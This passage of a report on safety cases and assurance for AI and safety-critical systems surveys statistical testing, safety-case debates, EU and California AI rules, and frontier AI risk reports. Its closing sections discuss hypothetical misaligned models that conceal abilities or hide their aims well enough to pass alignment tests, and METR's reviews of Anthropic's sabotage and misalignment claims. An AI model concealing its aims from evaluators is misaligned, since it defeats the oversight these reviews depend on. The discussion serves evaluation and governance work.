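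Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can define a dangerous situation as a range of values for each input. In another set of problems, the task is to prove or refute that a safety condition for a controlled system holds in every state within given limits, not just near a few examples. The networks in this set have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The winner proved the condition in six of the 12 problems and refuted it in the other six.

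### Claims a standard could already require

Developers can also combine proof with measurement by running a verification tool on 10,000 held-out images and reporting the share on which the network is both correct and provably robust. One classifier in the competition labels 84% of such images correctly, and on 66% a tool proved it both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. If the images are a random sample, the 66% has the same 1.4-point margin of error as any other test result. But training for provable robustness can reduce accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, labels only 57% correctly.

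| Claim about a learned model | Evidence a standard could require now |
|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of a stated kind | 2,995 independent tests without a failure, or a larger test that allows some |
| A driving system fails less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 failure-free hours with an unchanged version |
| A small network with a few physical inputs keeps a stated safety property throughout a given range | A proof, checked with a second tool |
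| Small changes to an image do not alter the answer | The share of test images for which a tool proves this, if tools can handle the network |
| It fails less than once in a billion hours | None |
| It detects every pedestrian | None, because nobody can specify the claim formally |
| The test data represent the roads the car will meet | Counts of images for each listed condition, which support the claim but cannot establish it |

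A standard could set the confidence level, the calculation and the rule on repeated attempts, while leaving each project to derive its own failure rate. ISO/IEC is planning a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which could supply some of these rules. Developers of a stop-sign detector could then test it in haze at selected settings and, at least for small networks, add a proof that covers every setting in between. Developers still have to persuade an assessor by argument that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, that its definition of "pedestrian" is adequate, and that the test data match conditions on the road.

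## How well written safety justifications have worked

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, in the 1950s. Britain now requires them for railways, defence equipment and offshore oil platforms too. As with the justification in Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800, a reviewer decides whether the developer's reasons are good enough. Engineers and regulators have long argued about how well this works, mostly without the data to settle it.

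### The case for goal-based rules

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to a regulator. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that detailed rules alone would not have been enough, because rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in technology and fixed rules would have stifled innovation, including improvements to safety. Wilkinson regulated the British offshore industry for ten years and helped develop the safety case regime, so he is partly defending his own work.

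Offshore installations also vary widely, from floating drilling rigs to steel production platforms, and even similar platforms usually differ in design and equipment. Wilkinson argues that the US Navy can prescribe rules for its nuclear submarines because it operates only a few classes of them. By that reasoning, goal-based rules suit a specification as broad as ISO/PAS 8800, while a standard for pedestrian detection alone could prescribe much more.

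Goal-based rules also make a firm look for hazards itself, because it has to argue that its product is safe. If it only had to run a list of tests, it could comply even if the rule-makers had overlooked a hazard. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British offshore regime had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some operators had never examined their work in such a structured way before they wrote a safety case. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits and drawbacks, so its findings do not show that accidents became rarer.

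A written argument can also expose reasoning that a checklist hides. Tracy White, an engineer who works with safety cases, has found that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they completed tasks x, y and z, without explaining why those tasks are sufficient for their project. Full MC/DC on the braking function described earlier does not show why 30 km/h is the right threshold. A safety case should give a reason for that choice, which a reviewer can then challenge.

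Regulators do not have to choose one style. Cullen wanted both, and Britain and Australia combine safety cases with prescriptive rules offshore.

### The case against

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. At the time, many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued against making them the basis of US regulation. She summarised her objections in a 2014 mailing-list post titled *NYTimes*.

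Her main objection is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe starts from that conclusion, and a reviewer who reads a well-organised argument may come to share it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

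In a later message, Leveson contends that following a required process avoids the problem, because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator. That is too strong, since a developer who must test every equivalence class still decides what the classes are, and one who must reach full coverage can do so with tests that check very little. A reply on the mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators. Its writer had seen no difference in how assessors approached the two submissions, although this is one engineer's experience.

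Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, but in *Safety Cases* they call the objection credible. They reject another common criticism, that engineers only ever write the safety case at the end of development. However, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats writing the argument after development as a weakness of current practice. By then, changing the design is expensive, so engineers have a strong incentive to justify the existing one. For example, a firm that has spent a year labelling images for a neural network is unlikely to conclude that it should have used radar. AMLAS reduces this risk by having developers write each part of the argument as they complete the corresponding stage.

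Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments they receive. No regulator can be an expert in every method an applicant might use. She once spoke to a European regulator whose staff accepted probability calculations because the systems were too complex for them to understand in detail. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

Reviewing safety arguments also takes many people. According to Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per installation. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected that a safety-case regime there would end up without adequate oversight.

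Wilkinson replies that Britain and Australia rely on a well-paid, capable regulator to challenge each safety case, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. The approach therefore depends heavily on the reviewer, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not create a regulator. A car maker's assessor may be someone from another department or a company it pays, and neither is as well placed as a public regulator to reject a weak argument.

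Prescriptive product tests would make the reviewer's job easier. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford give the example of a baby walker, which must pass precisely defined tests with measurable results. In the American stair test, testers launch a walker holding a dummy towards the edge of a platform, and the walker must not fall off. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare two products. In *Software Certification* (2010), Wassyng and colleagues question whether safety cases suit software. Habli and colleagues cite that paper for the rival view that engineers would do better to develop and follow highly prescriptive standards for each kind of product.

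The argument criticizes conventional software standards as much as safety cases. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues maintain that a firm's development process should be irrelevant to certifying its software, and that certifiers examine the process only "because we can". Much of DO-178C and ISO 26262 concerns that process.

A product test for emergency braking could involve driving a car towards a pedestrian dummy at set speeds. It would produce comparable results, but 59 successful runs would support only the claim that the system fails less than 5% of the time in those conditions. Makers could also tune their systems to the dummy. Unlike a baby walker, a pedestrian detector might behave differently depending on what the person is wearing, such as a high-visibility jacket.

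### One braking system, two approaches

*Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2013) compares how developers could gain assurance in the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes through an assurance case and through prescriptive guidelines.

Prescriptive guidelines give developers a known set of objectives, and assessors can check whether each has been met in much the same way across projects. But the guidelines don't include an explicit explanation of why meeting those objectives is enough for this particular braking system. For example, if the most dangerous failure is that the software releases the brakes during landing, developers could meet every objective without recording which evidence rules out that failure.

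An assurance case starts with the ways the software could contribute to a hazard and explicitly links each to claims and evidence. Its weakness is that developers have no agreed list of sufficient evidence, so the result depends more on their skill and the reviewer's. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that assurance cases and prescriptive standards complement each other, and that an argument is valuable even where a prescriptive standard already applies.

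The comparison shows what information each approach produces, but not which one finds more errors. The four researchers were all from York, and they didn't plant faults in the software to test which approach would find them. Still, their conclusion fits the problem with learned models. Developers of a stop-sign detector could follow prescribed rules for counting missed signs and use an argument to explain why the permitted number of misses is safe.

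### What reviewers notice and miss

If safety depends on reviewers finding the flaws in an argument, it matters how common flaws are and how often reviewers notice them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases, two for European air traffic management and one for a proposed Swiss nuclear waste repository. They found faulty reasoning, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and arguments that left out key evidence.

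Greenwell and colleagues combined these findings with a survey of general fallacies to produce a list of 33 that matter in safety arguments, sorted into eight groups. Several could easily occur in a justification for an AI method. Choosing a detector only because other firms use it is an appeal to common practice. Testing it only on summer images relies on an unrepresentative sample. A developer who argues that a car is safe because each component is safe commits the fallacy of composition, since the components may interact badly.

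The study shows that serious organisations can publish safety arguments with flaws that a careful reader can find. Three safety cases are too few to show how common such fallacies are, and the study does not measure how many flaws a typical reviewer would miss. A fallacy in a safety case also does not mean that the system is unsafe.

Reviewers can miss even simple errors. The SMIRK paper passed the journal's peer review with the mismatched limit still in its results, although finding it only took comparing two numbers. Judging whether a type of neural network suits a task is much harder.

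*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. The interviewees found assurance cases helpful for communicating about safety across specialisms, but complained of poor software tools, weak links to the rest of development and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and people who have put effort into a method may overrate its benefits.

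One proposal would make expert review a requirement that an assessor can check. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) developed a method for safety cases and applied it to a driverless regional train in Germany. They list known problems with AI, such as poor robustness or inaccurate labels, and give each a requirement that is either met or not. For poor choices of model, they suggest requiring developers to justify the choice and "at least n independent experts" to approve the reasons, with n depending on how critical the application is.

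This is close to Clause 10 with a reviewer added, and an assessor could check it by counting signatures. How much it would achieve depends on whether the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert misses 40% of the flaws in an argument. If their mistakes are independent, three experts will all miss only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the flaws. But suppose that 30% of the flaws lie in assumptions that everyone in the field shares, so that no expert notices them, and that each expert misses one in seven of the others. Each expert still misses 40% overall, but the three together miss

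0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 30.2%

Adding more experts of the same kind would barely help. Requiring experts from different fields, or one whose job is to argue against the choice, might help more. Schnitzer and colleagues do call for teams of safety, AI and domain specialists elsewhere in their method.

### How little anyone has tested

Leveson points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, uses prescriptive regulation rather than safety cases. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway explain why a good safety record proves little about the standards an industry follows. They both worked at NASA and wrote the paper after organising a 2014 workshop on whether standards for safety-critical software work.

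Careful developers might build safe aircraft and also comply with standards, even if the standards don't make the aircraft safer. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without being required to follow a standard. Nobody has accurately measured how compliance relates to safety, because serious failures are rare and assessors vary in how strictly they apply the rules. A standard that worked for older aircraft may also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

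The same reasoning undermines claims against safety cases. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the statement. Even if the figures were right, drilling for oil and flying passengers involve such different dangers that the type of regulation might explain little of the difference in accident rates.

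Part of the difficulty is deciding what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway describe several possibilities, and Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 looks different under each:

| A standard works if it ... | What Clause 10 could contribute |
|---|---|
| Limits uncertainty about whether the product is safe | Little, since it concerns the choice of method and not the finished model |
| Prevents or catches particular mistakes | It could stop a developer from choosing a plainly unsuitable technology |
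| Makes developers more competent, or keeps out incompetent ones | Writing down reasons may lead a team to learn about alternatives |
| Gives assessors a means of demanding improvements | An assessor can reject a poor justification, but has no criteria to cite |

Researchers could test some of these effects by giving engineers documents with planted faults and counting how many they find, or by asking many assessors to interpret the same requirement and checking whether they agree. Graydon and Holloway warn that professionals are hard to recruit and that few would volunteer enough time to write a full safety argument. Companies also keep their fault records confidential.

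Several years later, Habli and colleagues still judge the evidence for safety cases to be poor. The main review they found relied on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, little of which was systematic. They add that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, because it uses money and time that engineers could spend on other safety work. A fair test would therefore compare a safety case with the best alternative use of the same money and time. In the stop-sign example, this might mean comparing 500 hours spent on the argument with 500 hours spent collecting images of signs in heavy rain.

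Neither side of the debate can therefore treat its own approach as the proven one.

### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

Both sides cite accidents because they lack good data. Critics of safety cases most often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave led the official Nimrod Review, published in 2009.

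BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. It should have identified the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". When BAE handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The independent adviser did not correct this assumption, which is the kind of confirmation bias Leveson describes.

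The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. However, engineers had introduced the dangerous design features decades before anyone wrote the safety case, so it was a missed opportunity to find the danger rather than the source of it. It may also have given people false confidence. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and focusing them on the main risks. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

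The Boeing 737 MAX is the corresponding example for prescriptive rules. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes MCAS, a software function that relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, so more thorough testing against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

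The mistake was in the safety assessment that produced the requirements. Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In the real emergencies, crews faced several warnings at once. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, US rules would have barred a design in which a single failure could cause it.

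Graydon and Holloway had described this limit of DO-178C years earlier, noting that the standard takes its requirements from a safety analysis of the whole aircraft, which is outside its scope. *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, by Leveson and Thomas, argues that flawed requirements are the largest contributor to accidents involving software, and that more rigorous development does not prevent such flaws. Leveson's preference for prescriptive regulation is therefore a call for regulators to require rigorous hazard analysis, not a defence of coverage targets.

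A safety case might have prevented the 737 MAX crashes by exposing the assumption about pilots, if a capable reviewer had questioned it. But the Nimrod's safety case also contained assumptions that a reviewer could have questioned, and nobody did so effectively. With both aircraft, people made a mistake about a hazard and the independent checks failed to catch it.

One accident can show that a type of failure is possible under a given regime, but showing that the regime makes accidents more likely requires comparing accident rates for similar systems under different rules. Even then, the comparison could be misleading by chance. Suppose one regime averages four accidents per decade and a better one averages two. If accidents occur independently, the better regime will still have at least as many accidents as the worse one in about 27% of decades.

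### Rules that combine the two styles

Several newer approaches are meant to keep the flexibility of a safety case while giving reviewers more to check. UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It requires a safety case and lists many topics to address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. Some topics are mandatory, and some are only suggestions. Developers may leave out many of the others but must record why, for example because the vehicle contains no machine learning.

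With this approach, an assessor can check whether developers have addressed each listed topic before judging the quality of their argument. If developers have ignored a topic and given no reason, they have not complied. The lists also work against confirmation bias by including problems that developers might prefer not to consider. If SMIRK's developers had been required to discuss how clothing affects detection, they would have had a reason to report results for the road worker separately.

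UL 4600 does not specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. Developers have to choose these, along with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold once vehicles are on the road. If an argument allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not disprove it, but repeated incidents across the fleet would. This monitoring partly makes up for weak evidence before launch, although people on the road bear the risk while the data accumulate.

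With a long list, a team could write a sentence about each of several hundred topics without thinking hard about any of them, which would reproduce the paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised. A list also goes out of date, because it omits problems that nobody had thought of when it was written.

Researchers supported by the FAA and NASA instead reduced the requirements to three "Overarching Properties". *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to write and assess arguments that a product has these properties. The table applies the properties to the simple braking function and to a learned pedestrian detector.

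| Property | Meaning | Braking function | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour | 30 km/h is the right threshold | "Pedestrian" includes wheelchair users, and the permitted miss rate is safe |
| Correctness | The product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions | The code brakes at 31 km/h with an obstacle, and not at 30 | The detector stays within its permitted miss rate in rain and at night |
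| Innocuity | Any part that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect | No forgotten maintenance mode can disable the brakes | Nothing else that the network has learned makes the car dangerous |

The Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) make it harder to overlook a gap in a safety justification. A developer who achieved full MC/DC would have evidence of correctness and innocuity but would still have to argue for intent, which is where the assessment of MCAS went wrong. For a neural network, innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers cannot identify which weights are not needed to meet any requirement. The properties specify what a substitute for structural coverage would have to establish, but they do not provide a substitute.

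Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, focuses on the argument itself. Developers may use only a few forms of reasoning and must state the extra assumptions each step needs. They also search for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For each defeater, they must change the system, find evidence against the defeater, or record it as a remaining risk that someone has to accept.

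The flaw in the 0.90 threshold of Hawkins's stop-sign argument would be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the argument, and the developers could answer it only by measuring recall directly. Searching for defeaters gives developers and reviewers a reason to look for problems, and a reviewer can ask to see the defeaters. But a firm can still list only the defeaters it knows it can answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to ask how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is

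weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C) ]

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a weight of zero, however impressive it looks. Suppose the claim is that a new detector will miss fewer than 5% of stop signs, and the evidence is that other firms have used the same type of detector successfully. That would be true whether the new detector turned out well or badly, so it has almost no weight for this claim. It does support the weaker claim that the method is capable of producing a good detector.

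A test can have much more weight. A detector that misses 1% of frames has a 55% chance of passing 59 independent frames without a miss, while one that misses 10% has only a 0.2% chance. Passing is about 280 times as likely for the better detector. For detectors that miss 4% and 6%, the ratio is only about 3.5, so the same test barely distinguishes them. Developers could do this calculation before collecting any images and choose a longer test if the weight was too low. But for most parts of a safety case, such as the claim that the requirements cover all the hazards, the probabilities would be guesses.

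### Recent work on safety cases for AI

Research on safety cases for AI has mostly produced new ways to write them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from aviation and nuclear engineering fit modern AI poorly. Engineers usually specify what an aircraft system will do before they build it, but developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training. When a firm builds on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model, so the firm's safety case describes a version no longer in use.

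Lee and colleagues also find that safety cases are hard to compare because organisations use the same words for different things. One team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They propose standard types of claims, arguments and evidence, with templates for combining them, and envisage a registry in which oversight bodies could compare approved safety cases. Common terms would help a reviewer see that one firm had tested its detector in fog and another had only argued that fog was rare. But two firms could fill in the same template with different tests and thresholds, so their results would still not be comparable.

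The main example is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Nobody has a definitive list of correct decisions for such a system, so developers may argue that it performs no worse than the existing process. This argument can be reasonable, depending on how good that process is. If the AI agrees with a human panel on 90% of tenders, the figure does not show which was right about the other 10%.

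*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* focuses on how engineers work rather than on notation or tools. In its method, engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe and use what they find to change the design while they still can. The infusion pump example shows how to apply the method, but not whether teams that use it build safer products.

A 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, comes closer to evaluating an argument. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case claiming that an AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They struggled to quantify their confidence, but the attempt made them examine the safety case more closely, which improved it. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they also had several language models estimate the probabilities, compare their reasons and revise their answers. Reproducible estimates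 can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may share blind spots, as human experts from one field can. Researchers could test for this by planting known flaws in a set of safety cases and counting how many the models and human reviewers each detect.

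## AI laws and frontier AI developers: duties without agreed tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of these duties are goal-based, like Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800. The Act affects cars only indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI in vehicles that need EU type approval.

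### Which duties come with a number or a method

| Duty for high-risk systems | Threshold in the Act | Way of checking in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15) | None; developers declare the level and the metrics | None; the Commission must encourage benchmarks |
| As much resilience as possible to errors and faults (Article 15) | None | None, although the Act suggests backup systems |
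| Relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10) | None | Developers examine the data for bias and gaps |
| Testing before sale (Article 9) | Developers set metrics and thresholds in advance | Tests against those metrics |
| Overseers able to "correctly interpret" the output (Article 14) | None | None |
| Confirming a match made by remote biometric identification (Article 14) | Two people | Each verifies the match separately |
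| Keeping automatic logs (Article 19) | Six months | Inspection of the records |

The only fixed numbers concern procedures, such as having two people confirm a match. An inspector can easily check that both people did so, but both may have been careless. Article 9 stops a developer from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but two makers of recruitment software could still choose 80% and 95% accuracy and both call their choice appropriate.

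Article 14 is harder to apply because it concerns what a person understands. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a developer could satisfy a permissive reading of it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the answer. If the map for a pedestrian detector highlights a road worker, an overseer may conclude that the network has recognised a person. But the map would look much the same if the network had reacted to the worker's high-visibility jacket instead.

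Regulators could test this duty by showing overseers 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and counting how many errors they catch with and without the explanations. If overseers caught 30 with the explanations and 29 without, the explanations would have barely helped. Someone would still have to decide whether catching 30 of the 40 errors was enough.

### Standards still in preparation

The Act's drafters expected technical standards to supply the missing detail. Under Article 40, a developer who follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to conform with the duties that the standard covers. Such a standard would play much the same role as the tables of methods in ISO 26262.

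In December 2025, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues reported in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that the European standards bodies were still working on these documents, including prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both sets of duties until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The Commission thus treated the lack of standards as a reason to delay the duties, whereas ISO published Clause 10 without waiting for agreed methods.

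Buscemi and colleagues tried to fill the gap by grouping the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, dividing these into 48 smaller ones and matching them with 66 verification activities drawn from standards, audit manuals and research papers. They classed only 13 of the 66 activities as tests, which measure how the system behaves. The rest are controls, which concern procedures and records.

All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system. None measures whether overseers interpret its output correctly. The only activity listed under accuracy and uncertainty is a review of how well calibrated the system's confidence is, but a calibrated system can still be useless. For example, if one message in ten is an attack, a detector that gives every message a 10% chance of being an attack is perfectly calibrated but can't tell attacks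 from ordinary traffic.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their mapping to a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The mapping produced a useful list of evidence to collect, including detection rates, speed under heavy traffic and results from simulated attacks. But the published example gives neither a detection rate nor a minimum that the system must reach. Some entries describe tests that engineers have run, while others describe what they should do. The researchers do not intend the mapping to be prescriptive and expect particular industries to add their own metrics.

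Even without pass marks, the mapping gives two assessors the same starting list and makes it obvious when a firm has produced only paperwork. It would be stronger if it required at least one test for every duty about how a system performs.

### An audit that tried to measure vagueness

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audited three voluntary documents for security: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. None of the three was written mainly to provide security.

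Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded as a concern any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity, and sorted the concerns by cause. One cause was an "under-defined process", meaning that the document lacked instructions needed to carry out a step securely. Four industry experts then checked some of the concerns, and the researchers kept those that at least three experts accepted.

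| Document | Concerns | Caused by under-defined processes | Rated high or extremely high | Published "compliance-security gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 32 (41%) | 49 (63%) | 69% |
| ICO | 30 | 9 (30%) | 19 (63%) | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 19 (68%) | 17 (61%) | 75% |

The audit defines the gap as the share of concerns rated high or extremely high, so the last two columns should agree, but they do not, and a later passage gives NIST's gap as 56%. The audit also describes the gap as the share of serious risks that a document leaves unaddressed, which the formula does not measure. A document whose only flaw was serious would score 100%.

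The score for root causes is no better. The researchers calculated each cause's share of the total risk, then averaged the shares. Because the shares add up to 1, their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI scored 0.33 because its concerns had three causes, and the others scored 0.25 because theirs had four. The audit nevertheless cites ALTAI's 0.33 as evidence of under-defined processes.

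Another score, meant to show exposure to attack, actually measures how concentrated the causes are. It multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. A document with a single flaw would score 1, the maximum, while one with 1,000 equally serious flaws spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25.

The simple counts are more informative. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, and 60 of the 136 concerns came from missing instructions. For example, NIST's text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. But an earlier audit by Stevens and colleagues found 148 problems in three established digital security standards, which are more specific. Neither count measures whether organisations that follow vague guidance suffer more attacks.

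The experts also rejected the researchers' criticism that the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce. They replied that an organisation could document the consultation, which would let an auditor check it. The record would prove that the consultation took place, but not that the officer's advice was sound.

### What frontier developers must justify

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers can't write a requirement like "detect 95% of stop signs within 80 metres", because users apply the models to almost any task. Laws for these models therefore depend even more on the developer's own justification.

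Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign it define levels of risk, decide which levels are acceptable and add a safety margin. Before releasing a model, they must justify in detail why its risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

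That last duty would improve Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800. For example, a car maker that justified its detector by its success on German roads would have to state that this reasoning no longer applied if the car was sold in a country with different signs. A reviewer could then watch for that change.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish summaries of their risk assessments and report serious incidents. They may not make materially false statements about these risks.

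SB 53 thus defines the harm precisely but sets no maximum probability for it and specifies no test. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but a company with a weak framework has committed to less. Outsiders can at least criticise the published framework before an accident.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page example of such a justification. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

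The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also claims to have considered the right threats. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations and the safeguards that would limit the damage.

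The claim about unnoticed misalignment depends on four weaker judgements. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately harmful training and the way it trained these models.

Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely if it has none. Together, the four raise the odds against misalignment to 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which leaves a 6% chance of misalignment. But all four might depend on one assumption, such as that Anthropic's researchers would recognise misalignment if they saw it. In the extreme case, they would count as a single piece of evidence, and the chance of misalignment would be 33%.

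Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

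These judgements are consistent, because a reviewer can have reasons to believe a conclusion that do not come from the argument under review. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 95% chance that a model is safe simply because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. A safe model would pass the alignment tests 99% of the time, but a dangerous one would hide its aims well enough to pass 80% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe becomes

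0.95 × 0.99 ÷ (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 96%

The reviewer agrees that the model is probably safe, but the tests have raised the reviewer's confidence by only about one percentage point. For a more capable successor, the reviewer might start with 50% confidence that it is safe, and the same result would raise this to only 55%. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing the tests, a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 95%. A weak justification may therefore do little harm while models are limited, but fail for more capable models, when the developer most needs it.

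This has begun to matter in METR's other reviews. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low, again partly because of their limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. By November, METR still considered the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

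A stated threshold is not enough if experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Developers can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did between risk reports for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer needs the recorded reasons to tell whether such a change was proper, as when a car maker adjusts its safety requirements.

### How independent the checks were

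Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

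METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

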